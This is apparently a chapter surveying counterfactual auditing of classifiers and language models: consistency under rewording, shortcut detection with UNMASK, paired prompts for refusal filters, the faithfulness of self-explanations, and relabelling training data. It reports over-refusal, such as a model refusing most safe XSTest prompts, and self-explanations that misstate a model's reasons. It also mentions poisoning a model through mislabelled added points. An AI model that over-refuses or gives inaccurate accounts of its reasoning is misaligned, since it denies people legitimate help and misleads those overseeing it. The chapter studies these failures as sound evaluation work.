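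Gill and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits, which cost far less than paying people. Researchers who compared these with human-written examples often preferred the machine-written ones because they followed the instructions more closely, but they were also easier for models. When the edit added a reasoning step to a DROP question, o3-mini's consistency was 60% on human-written examples and 76% on machine-written ones. For GPT-4 Turbo itself, the figures were 28% and 56%. A developer who tests a model only on machine-written edits may therefore overestimate its consistency.

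Newer models can still be oversensitive to changes in wording. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions with four variants each. Most variants keep the same answer, such as those that replace "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", but one kind reverses it. In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. If it had made errors independently at the original rate, that figure would have been about 95%, so the rewording caused most of the failures. The model did worst on the if-then rewrite shown above, where it got both the original and the variant right 72.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the edit that reverses the answer.

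GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of the questions, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so for 96.9%. A high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%. With this setting, GPT-5.4 improved on stacked negations (from 50% to 94%) but got worse at questions about "all" and "some" (from 92% to 20%), because it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. All the questions came from templates, so the rates for naturally worded questions may differ.

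Undersensitivity also appears when the edit requires a new answer instead of a switch from yes to no. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, for example "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city other than Madrid would be correct. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The open models they examined were more likely to repeat the old answer when they had been more confident in it. Few users would ask such questions, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday reliability, but they show that a model can answer a question correctly and still miss an added word that reverses its meaning.

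Comparing accuracy before and after the edits can miss such problems. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) changed logical terms such as "or" and "not" in reasoning problems and used a theorem prover to confirm that the correct answer stayed the same. After two rounds of edits, the accuracy of Gemma3-27B, an open model, had risen only from 81.2% to 82.1%. But individual answers kept switching between right and wrong, in nearly equal numbers each way.

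### From a pattern in the data to reliance by the model

Contrast sets show that a model fails, but they don't identify the shortcut feature behind the failure. The program UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts automatically and uses label-preserving edits to test whether a classifier relies on them.

Its main test case is MNLI, a collection of text pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first text implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older, fairly small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers for this task. UNMASK then works as follows:

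1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code does what the description says, and GPT-4o rewrites it if necessary. The program also merges near-duplicates. For MNLI, this left 172 of 625 candidates.
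3. The program runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that occur significantly more often with one label. The link has to appear in two separate parts of the data. The ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision go on to the next step.
4. GPT-4o edits examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without being told what it should be.
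5. The classifier scores both versions. If removing the pattern lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, UNMASK concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

Because the patterns are written as code, the same definition can be used to find them, confirm their removal and later sort the training data into groups. One of the ten patterns is a negation word in the second text, shortened here to `any(w in hypothesis.split() for w in ['no', 'not', 'never'])`. Among pairs with this pattern, 53% were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others. UNMASK expresses this as an odds ratio, (0.53/0.47) ÷ (0.28/0.72), or about 2.9. Other patterns include a large overlap in words between the two texts, which is associated with entailment, and a second text more than 1.5 times as long as the first,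 which is associated with the neutral label.

In one pair of texts, the first says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the second says that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the second text to say that the temples cannot use the pagoda form because the style is unknown, and removed the word "all" twice from the first. These edits removed the negation words on UNMASK's list, but the texts still contradict each other.

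BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. For BERT's nine, removing the pattern lowered the probability of the associated label by 6.7 to 15.0 points on average. Both models were trained on the same data, so the correlations were identical and only their reliance on the patterns differed. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a classifier relies on the pattern. The classifier may have learned a better feature that makes the pattern redundant, or the pattern may be too rare to affect training much.

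Ravuru and Srivastava also point to the pattern that neither model relied on, in which one text has a word like "always" and the other a word like "never". It had the highest odds ratio, 10.0. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the pattern, because the test had only 27 examples. The average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that BERT was found to use, so a larger sample might well have changed this result. A better example is the pattern in which the first text contains a word such as "there" or "is" and the second contains "no" or "none". Its odds ratio is 5.4, but removing it from 78 examples had almost no effect on RoBERTa's predictions.

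In two collections of film reviews, IMDb and SST-2, the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". UNMASK had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 patterns it found, and BERT relied on none of those 13 when judging whether reviews were positive. The edited reviews still had to express the same opinion, so BERT could recognise it from the rest of the text. BERT may therefore still use emotional language, even though it doesn't depend on these particular words.

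### Can a language model check the edits?

Step 5 works only if the edit preserves the correct label. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good classifier should lower the probability of contradiction, and UNMASK would wrongly count this drop as reliance on the pattern. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, and 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If the other 10% of MNLI edits each lowered the probability by 70 points, they alone would lower the average by 7 points, about as much as the smallest drops that UNMASK counted as reliance.

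RoBERTa's results make this explanation less likely for the patterns that only BERT used. Both models received the same edits, and if those edits had changed the labels, the predictions of RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have changed too. For the six patterns that affected both models, faulty edits could still account for some of the measured effect.

Automatic checking can also reject correct edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language-model judges on restaurant reviews that people had edited and labelled. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the correct ones, partly because of awkward wording that the human labels didn't cover. Losing correct edits is tolerable when edits are cheap, and a full UNMASK run on MNLI costs about $10. But if the judges reject some kinds of text more often than others, the remaining edits may not represent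 the data well.

### Repairing the classifiers

The patterns can also guide retraining. UNMASK groups the training examples by correct label and by whether a pattern is present. Several existing repair methods can use these groups, and nobody has to label them by hand.

For BERT on MNLI, the best repair was a version of "product of experts", which trains the classifier together with a small model that is given only the patterns. The small model already accounts for whatever the patterns predict, so the classifier gains little by learning them too. This version also gives extra weight to examples in rare groups. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the result on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share many words. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither implies the other.

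BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.48% on HANS and gained 4.08 points. Before the repair, BERT called almost every pair an entailment, which is correct for half of HANS. The repair is far from complete, since on the three types of pair where entailment is the wrong answer, the repaired BERT was right only 55%, 19% and 35% of the time.

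A different method, deep feature reweighting, worked better on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Classifiers trained on these comments tend to treat the mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. UNMASK's ten patterns included words for six of the eight identities that the dataset's creators had annotated, all but "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava then kept most of the network fixed and retrained only its last layer on groups of equal size.

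BERT's worst-group accuracy, over 16 combinations of identity and label, rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work reached 70.1% on the worst group using the same method with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic patterns did about as well.

Testing for reliance contributed little to this repair. One of the ten patterns had failed a stricter test that removed only that pattern. Including it anyway gave 70.67%, and the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The choice of repair method mattered much more. On MNLI, retraining only BERT's last layer reduced worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%.

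Even a successful repair can change who is harmed by a classifier's errors. Ravuru and Srivastava also used product of experts on CivilComments, once with UNMASK's patterns and once with those from each of three simpler methods, such as picking the ten single words most closely tied to a label. With UNMASK's patterns, BERT wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments mentioning each of the eight identities, such as Black people, and its accuracy on these comments was up to 6.1 points higher. But it missed more toxic comments mentioning each identity, and its accuracy on those was up to 5.9 points lower. The comparison is with other repaired models, so it doesn't show how many errors moved relative to the original classifier. Average accuracy over all 16 groups differed by less than 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the trade-off.

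UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code. It can count words or compare lengths, but it can't express a shortcut based on topic or writing style. It also usually removes several patterns in one edit. The Nepal edit removed four, including the "always" and "never" pattern, so the resulting drop in probability doesn't show how much each contributed. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured drop as an upper bound on the effect of any single pattern.

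### Paired prompts for safety filters

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers to prompts. In its safety section, apologetic phrases were strongly associated with the preferred answer. They didn't test a model on this data, so their work doesn't show whether one relies on the pattern. But a language model could plausibly learn to refuse whenever a request contains an alarming word.

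A language model that refuses harmful requests is in effect a classifier with two classes, "answer" and "refuse". XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, tests such models with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill a process", meaning to stop a computer program. Changing "process" to "person" changes the correct response from "answer" to "refuse", so a model that looks only for the word "kill" will get one of the two questions wrong.

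*Safe Transformer* (2026) shows why a test needs both safe and unsafe prompts. It describes a language model with an added internal switch that controls whether it refuses. On XSTest, this model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones. The original model, without the switch, answered 94.8% of the safe prompts but refused only 42.0% of the unsafe ones. Overall accuracy on the 450 prompts was about 62% with the switch and 71% without it, but those totals don't show that the first model is badly oversensitive and the second badly undersensitive.

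*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports better results for a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B with extra training in how to refuse. The model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a separate test set and refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, or 9.2% with other instructions. The low refusal rate on safe prompts is evidence that it wasn't refusing everything.

A published XSTest score may leave out the unsafe prompts. The over-refusal score in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for instance, uses only the 250 safe prompts, so a model that answers every request, including harmful ones, would get a perfect score. The paper therefore adds a test with 1,539 prompts that the model should refuse and 1,539 closely matched ones that it should answer, and reports the refusal rate for each set separately. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) makes the prompts more similar by removing or changing whatever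 made some of the safe ones safe. The experts made the same kind of label-changing edit for contrast sets, and developers could score these prompts in the same way, by counting the pairs in which the model answers the safe prompt and refuses the unsafe one.

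## Asking a language model what would change its answer

When the classifier is a language model, an auditor can skip the search and ask the model. If it estimates that a house costs less than $1.5 million, the auditor can ask for the smallest change to the house that would make it answer "more". This takes one prompt and no gradients. The reply is in plain language, but it may be wrong. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) introduced a simple check, which is to give the edited input back to the same model and see whether the prediction flips. Whether it flipped depended heavily on the model and the task.

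Checking whether an edit flips the model's prediction requires a fresh conversation, because a model that can still see the request for a different answer may give one simply because it was asked to. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the check on seven open models, both in a fresh conversation and with the earlier turns still in view. When the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, Llama 3.3 70B's edits flipped its prediction 67% of the time in a fresh conversation and 99% with the earlier turns in view. For school mathematics problems, which the model had to rewrite so that the answer became a given number, Mistral 24B's rate rose from 0% to 86%. Keeping the earlier turns can also lower the rate. For yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, Llama's fell from 90% to 77%.

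In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to rewrite a problem about a box of sweets so that the final weight would be 25 pounds. The correct answer to its new version was 22 pounds. In a fresh conversation, the model answered 26.

### Three tasks with known boundaries

A fresh conversation can show whether an edit is valid, but checking whether it is also minimal requires knowing where the decision boundary is. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three tasks small enough to try every possible input. The income task covers 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The other two tasks cover 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients, each described by four features. Once a model's prediction for every input has been recorded, the true closest counterfactual for any input can be looked up. The predictions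 don't have to be accurate for this to work.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results, so 1 is the distance between opposite corners of the data. The overshoot is how much farther away a valid edit is than the closest flip. One prompt asked for any change that would flip the prediction. The other asked for the smallest such change and explained the distance measure. Averaged over seven models, the results were:

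| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: overshoot | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

OpenAI's o3 shows the problem with the first prompt. Its edits were valid every time, but they overshot by 16%, 42% and 50% of the data's span on the three tasks. When it had to make a house expensive, 46% of its answers were the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. An edit that large will flip almost any prediction, so we learn very little from it about where the boundary is.

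With the second prompt, o3's validity fell to 50%, 40% and 32%. No model found the exact closest counterfactual for more than 32% of the inputs in any task, and the average was 14.9%. An edit that flips the prediction but is larger than necessary still gives an upper bound on the margin, so it is more useful to an auditor than a failed edit, which only makes the model look more sensitive than it is.

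### Why the models miss

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the edits failed because the models had no stable decision boundary. They reworded the income question in 50 ways and collected Llama 3.3 70B's predictions for each wording. The predictions changed with the wording only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all 50 wordings.

Difficulty computing distances may limit the weaker models, but it can't explain why o3's edits failed for 60% of the houses. In 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one. The three reasoning models, including o3, got 98% to 100% right. The other four got 58% to 72%, where guessing would give 25%.

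The remaining explanation is that the models didn't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while editing houses and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model instead reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general. They then prompted it to propose an edit, predict how it would answer in a new conversation, adjust the edit, and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the overshoot rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

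In one trace from this experiment, the model considered cutting 500 square feet from a 10,000-square-foot house and reasoned that size matters a lot, so the cut "might be enough". The model had no way to run itself on the edited house within one reply, which fits this explanation. But the traces come from a single model, so the explanation is the best one left, not an established one.

### Reviews and sentence pairs

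Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got much higher flip rates in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one text implies another, then edited the text as little as possible to flip its own prediction.

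Size made a large difference. From the smallest to the largest Llama model, the flip rate rose from 4% to 89% on reviews and from 20% to 89% on text pairs. Across all settings, each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. That average hides a ceiling, though. Over both tasks and all prompts, Qwen's flip rate was 91.5% with 32 billion parameters and 90.5% with 72 billion. (Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their own main results the larger model of a family was ahead in 12 of 18 comparisons.)

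Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt in which the model first lists the words behind its prediction and then changes only those. They conclude that this prompt lowers the flip rate, but their detailed results are more mixed. Over all models, the rate was 63%, against 62% for the plain prompt and 65% for one that kept the model's first answer in view while it wrote the edit. The drop shows up in models with 14 billion parameters or more, where the rate was 85%, against 89% for the plain prompt and 92% for the other. Yet 46% of the edits fell on passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 40% for the plain prompt. An auditor who judged edits by how sensible they look would therefore have picked the prompt with the lowest flip rate for those larger models.

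The two studies seem to contradict each other. When Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for the smallest change that would flip its prediction, its edits succeeded only 10% to 25% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 82% to 96% of the time in the later study. The models are so similar that most of the gap must come from the tasks and prompts. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes few letters but reverses the meaning, so it probably moves the text far past the decision boundary, whereas adding 500 square feet to a house is a small change by any measure.

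Kalyvas and colleagues also didn't know the smallest edit that would flip each prediction. They measured how much of the text had changed and how similar the meaning was, and they say that a good score doesn't mean an edit is the smallest possible. In their sample prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Removing one of the three complaints might have been enough. So despite the high flip rates on text, the edits could still have been much larger than necessary, as Mayne and colleagues found when they asked for any change at all.

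### Newer models

The most recent model in the study with known boundaries was o3, from April 2025. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24, but it was 0.28 when the same models answered about "capable AI agents in general". The largest models were no better at predicting themselves in particular. This resembles the DeepSeek traces, in which the model relied on general knowledge about houses.

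Explanations can also mention a factor that usually doesn't change the decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 by raising a probability stated in the prompt. The model acknowledged the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the 2025 study. The team had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, classify records about patients, employees and others and explain each answer. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar record with at most two features changed, both with and without the explanation. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed 11% to 37%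 of the gap to perfect prediction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations helped both people and language models, but the gain was about 15 points for a strong model, compared with 30 for a weak one.

Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all the predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

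Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations closed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the gap than another model's explanations of the same answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The trained models could do this for new cases, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well.

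An auditor doesn't have to settle this question, because even the favourable results show only that an explanation helps predict the model's answer to a given nearby input. A heart patient's doctor may correctly learn from an explanation that blood pressure matters to the model and still not know whether the prediction flips at 130 or 150.

### Verifying a flip and searching around it

The model's reply is still useful as a place to start. As with edits written by a separate language model, the auditor should treat it as a guess and test it:

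1. Run the original input and the proposed edit in fresh conversations, several times each.
2. If the prediction doesn't flip, search outward. Make the same change larger, doubling it each time, until the prediction flips.
3. Search inward from the flip by halving the distance to the last input that didn't flip.
4. Test other inputs that are closer to the original than the best flip so far. If there are few enough, test them all.
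5. Go a little beyond the flip and check that the new prediction holds.

Repeating the prompt matters because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Ten identical answers only show, with 95% confidence, that other answers come up less than about 26% of the time. Thirty identical answers lower that limit to about 10%. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 repetitions, and in one of their cases Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of them. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. If the model always gives its most likely answer, repeating the prompt adds little, and rewording it is better.

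This invented example uses the same house features and distance measure as Mayne and colleagues. A model predicts that a house of 3,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs less than $1.5 million. An auditor asks for the smallest change that would flip this prediction, and the model gives 3,500 square feet. The auditor tests that house and the prediction stays the same. The auditor then keeps doubling the change, testing 4,000, 5,000 and 7,000 square feet, and the prediction first flips at 7,000. Further tests between 5,000 and 7,000 show that 6,000 flips the prediction and 5,500 doesn't.

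The best flip so far adds 3,000 square feet. Sizes range from 500 to 10,000, so its distance is (3,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.079. Adding just a bathroom or a floor gives a distance of 0.083, which is too far. Changing the number of bedrooms by one gives 0.0625, so the size can also change by 500 square feet. With sizes in steps of 500, only 16 houses are closer than the best flip: ten that differ only in size, and six with one bedroom more or fewer and a size of 2,500, 3,000 or 3,500.

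The auditor has already tested four of these and now runs the other twelve. Only the house with four bedrooms and 3,500 square feet flips the prediction, at a distance of 0.076. This is the true closest counterfactual, and the auditor found it by testing 18 of the 1,599 changed houses. The model's proposal had the right size but the wrong number of bedrooms. With more features, there are soon too many closer inputs to test them all, and the result is again only an upper bound on the margin.

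The last step guards against a flip that is real but easily undone by further changes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000 would get her the loan. She will assume that $15,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is two years older. If the classifier's decision boundary is irregular, either assumption could be wrong. In the paper's example with real German credit data, a decision tree would approve an applicant who saved 100 marks, but the advice was only guaranteed to hold if the applicant didn't also open a checking account.

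## Choosing which training data to change

A developer who has found a fault in a classifier can often repair it by changing the training data and training again. What to change depends on the cause:

| Cause | Evidence | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The model misclassifies training examples that are far from the decision boundary, and people who check them agree with the model. | Correct the labels. |
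| Missing group | The misclassified examples are far from the boundary, but their labels are right and they resemble each other. | Collect more examples of that group. |
| Shortcut feature | Changing one irrelevant feature flips many predictions, and accuracy is low where that feature and the label disagree. | Add examples that break the link. |
| Small margins | Tiny changes flip correct predictions, and the changes have no feature in common. | Train on perturbed inputs. |

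Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggested looking for misclassified training examples far from the boundary, which could indicate data errors or groups with too few examples. They didn't test this, but their results on handwritten digits make it plausible, because the mistakes were almost always close to the boundary. One network classified an 8 as a 3 with a score of 98%, but the boundary between 3 and 8 was only 0.16 away, and the next closest class was 0.56 away. A mistake that close to the boundary is usually a hard case. When a mistake is far from it, the rest of the data strongly supports a different label, and someone has to look at the example to see why.

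Large networks can memorise wrong labels, and those examples then don't show up as mistakes. Each digit network trained on half of the images and classified all of them correctly, but misclassified about 2.4% of the other half. Checking each half with the network that didn't train on it avoids this problem.

A gap in the data can also have two of these causes at once. A wolf classifier that relies on snow was probably trained on few photographs of wolves on grass, so adding more would both supply the missing group and remove the shortcut.

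Examples near the boundary have the most effect on training. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained new networks on the 9,463 digit images closest to their flip points and reached 97.9% test accuracy. The same number of randomly chosen images gave 96.2%, and the images farthest from their flip points gave 90.6%.

### The fewest labels that flip a prediction

If wrong labels are the likely cause, checking every label may be too expensive. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, look for the smallest set of training labels that would have to change for one particular prediction to flip. Trying every possible set would mean retraining the model each time, so they estimate the effect with an influence function, a formula for how the model's weights shift when a few training examples change:

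Δw ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ.

Here N is the number of training examples, H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and ∇ℓ is the change in the loss gradient when one example gets the other label. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, but the weights have to move against the gradient to reach the new minimum.) The method has four steps:

1. For each training example, estimate how much swapping its label would change the predicted probability in question.
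2. Sort the examples, starting with the one that pushes hardest towards the other class.
3. Go down the list and add up the estimates until the total carries the prediction across the threshold.
4. Swap those labels, retrain, and check whether the prediction flips.

Suppose a model gives a comment a 58% probability of being hate speech, and the threshold is 50%. If swapping the three most influential training labels would lower this by 4, 3 and 2 points, the estimate is 51% after two swaps and 49% after three, so the set has three labels.

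Yang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on loan records, film reviews, essays, hate speech and tweets. Finding a set of labels to change took 0.02 to 0.3 seconds per prediction. The sets averaged 67 of 21,120 labels for loans, 49 of 9,632 for hate speech, and 139 of 6,920 for film reviews.

In "Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction", the search found a set of training points to relabel for only 61% of the loan predictions and about 76% of the essay predictions. When it did find one, retraining flipped the prediction in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset. The abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" flip a prediction is therefore wrong.

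The sets can reveal biased labels. The team gave every loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants tagged X as defaulters. These wrong labels made up roughly 18% of the training data. The wrong labels accounted for 60% of the average set when the model misclassified someone tagged X, but only 23% when it misclassified someone tagged Y.

A set can still contain mostly correct labels. In another test, Yang and colleagues first swapped 30% of the training labels, then searched for sets behind the resulting mistakes. For loans, the average set had 11.6 wrong labels and 22.9 correct ones, so 34% were wrong, only slightly more than the 30% in the training data as a whole. For film reviews, 38% were wrong. The share was much higher for hate speech, at 87%, but only 11% of those texts were hate speech before the swap, so about 78% of all the "hate" labels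 were wrong if the swaps were spread evenly.

In one of their examples, a model wrongly flagged the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and correcting the label of one training text, "TRUTH NO LIE", reversed the prediction. The two texts have no words in common. The prediction was probably so close to the threshold that many other corrections would also have reversed it.

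So a developer should compare the labels in the set with the original records before changing any of them. The size of the set can also help reveal corrupted labels, because it shrank as the researchers corrupted up to 30% of the labels, while test accuracy hardly changed. The formula assumes a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Logistic regression meets this assumption, but neural networks generally don't.

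### Auditing label bias in neural networks

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, developed a version for neural networks to test whether a few biased labels could have determined a person's outcome. Swapping the person's gender in the input can't show this, because a network that learned from biased labels may still give men and women with the same record the same prediction.

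The method looks for a "counterfactual dataset", a copy of the training data with a few labels changed, such that a network trained on it gives the person a different prediction. It ranks the training examples by the average of two scores. The first treats the network as a linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ zᵢyᵢ, and labels with larger weights (positive or negative) matter more. The second measures how similarly the network processes the person and the training example by counting the hidden neurons that are active for both or inactive for both. The method then swaps the highest-ranked labels, retrains the network, and checks the prediction.

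The program could change about 0.1% of the labels, or one label in the three smallest datasets:

| Dataset | Labels it could change | People tested | Predictions flipped | Flipped by random choice of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 1 of 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 1 of 389 | 121 | 20 | 13 |
| German credit | 1 of 600 | 182 | 38 | 17 |
| Compas | 4 of 3,702 | 200 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 18 of 18,000 | 200 | 18 | 5 |
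| Bank marketing | 19 of 18,292 | 200 | 24 | 9 |
| Adult income | 28 of 27,132 | 200 | 44 | 15 |

In total, the method flipped 174 of 1,113 predictions (16%), while random choice flipped 70. For the three smallest datasets, Kim and colleagues also tried every eligible label and found that 65 predictions could flip. The method had found 61 of them. They couldn't compare the method with influence functions, which took from just under one hour to 70 hours per person on the Student data.

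A flip shows that changing those labels would have changed the outcome. It doesn't show that the labels are biased, and the researchers don't present the altered data as a way to improve accuracy. They chose by hand which people to test and which labels the program could change, and their networks had only two small hidden layers.

A bigger problem is that some predictions may have flipped by chance. The program could train up to 280 networks for one person in the Adult data, stopping at the first flip. Networks trained on the same data can disagree about borderline cases if they start from different random weights. Kim and colleagues fixed the random seed, so we don't know how many of the 174 predictions would have flipped with no label changes. An auditor could find out by retraining on the original data with 280 different seeds.

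### Three ways to label an added point

The other repairs add examples, and each one needs a label. In the loan model, the refused applicant at (0, 0) has the closest flip point (2.4, 3.2). A developer who adds this point to the training data has three options:

| Label | Where retraining moves the boundary | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original label ("refuse") | Past the flip point, farther from the applicant | The change shouldn't affect the decision. |
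| New label ("approve") | Between the applicant and the flip point | The change should earn approval. |
| Even split (half each) | Nowhere, since it holds the boundary at the flip point | An expert wants the threshold exactly there. |

The table assumes that the model correctly refused the applicant and that retraining fits the new point. If the model had made a mistake, the "original label" would be the original input's correct label, not the model's prediction, and the boundary would move towards the input to correct the mistake. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary added one such flip point for every digit image that their network misclassified in training. Test accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%.

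The model already predicts the new label for a counterfactual, so adding the counterfactual to the training data with that label mostly reinforces what the model does. If the counterfactual is false, meaning it flips the prediction without changing the true class, the new label is wrong and training on it reinforces the shortcut.

Keeping the original label can also harm the model. If the added image is a 3 that has become a 5, labelling it "3" teaches the model to ignore the change that made it a 5. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that an attacker could distort a model by adding flip points with wrong labels.

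*Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses nearly even labels to copy a large "teacher" model's boundary to a smaller "student" model. The student learns from the teacher's scores, which are close to an even split near the boundary. In a two-dimensional example, a student trained on a few inputs and their counterfactuals followed the teacher's boundary more closely than one trained on twice as many ordinary inputs. The student also copies the parts of the boundary that the teacher gets wrong.

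### Repairing a planted age bias

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used the original-label rule to repair the credit card network that they had biased against younger customers by removing 70% of those under 35 from its training data. They selected two kinds of customer:

- those labelled "default" whose closest flip point was older
- those labelled "no default" whose closest flip point was younger

They added all these flip points to the training data with the customers' own labels and trained a new network. The first kind teaches the network that being older doesn't make a defaulter safe, and the second kind teaches it that being younger doesn't make a reliable customer default. Age fell from third to 11th place, and test accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%.

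The gain in accuracy is about seven customers in 10,000, which is too small to mean much. The network trained on the complete data had reached 81.8%, so most of the lost accuracy was not recovered. This makes sense because the problem was a group missing from the training data, and flip points contain no new information about how young customers repay.

The test was also easy in one respect, since the researchers had planted the bias and knew which feature to repair. They measured success by how much age influenced the flip directions. They didn't report how often the network wrongly predicted default for young customers before and after the repair, which is what those customers would care about.

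The added points may have changed more than the network's use of age. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary generally advise using constrained flip points in which only the problem feature changes, but here they used each customer's ordinary closest flip point. If that point also had a larger payment, the "default" label would train the network to predict default despite the larger payment. They checked the most influential features and the principal components and found that only the role of age had changed, but they say they can't rule out unintended consequences.

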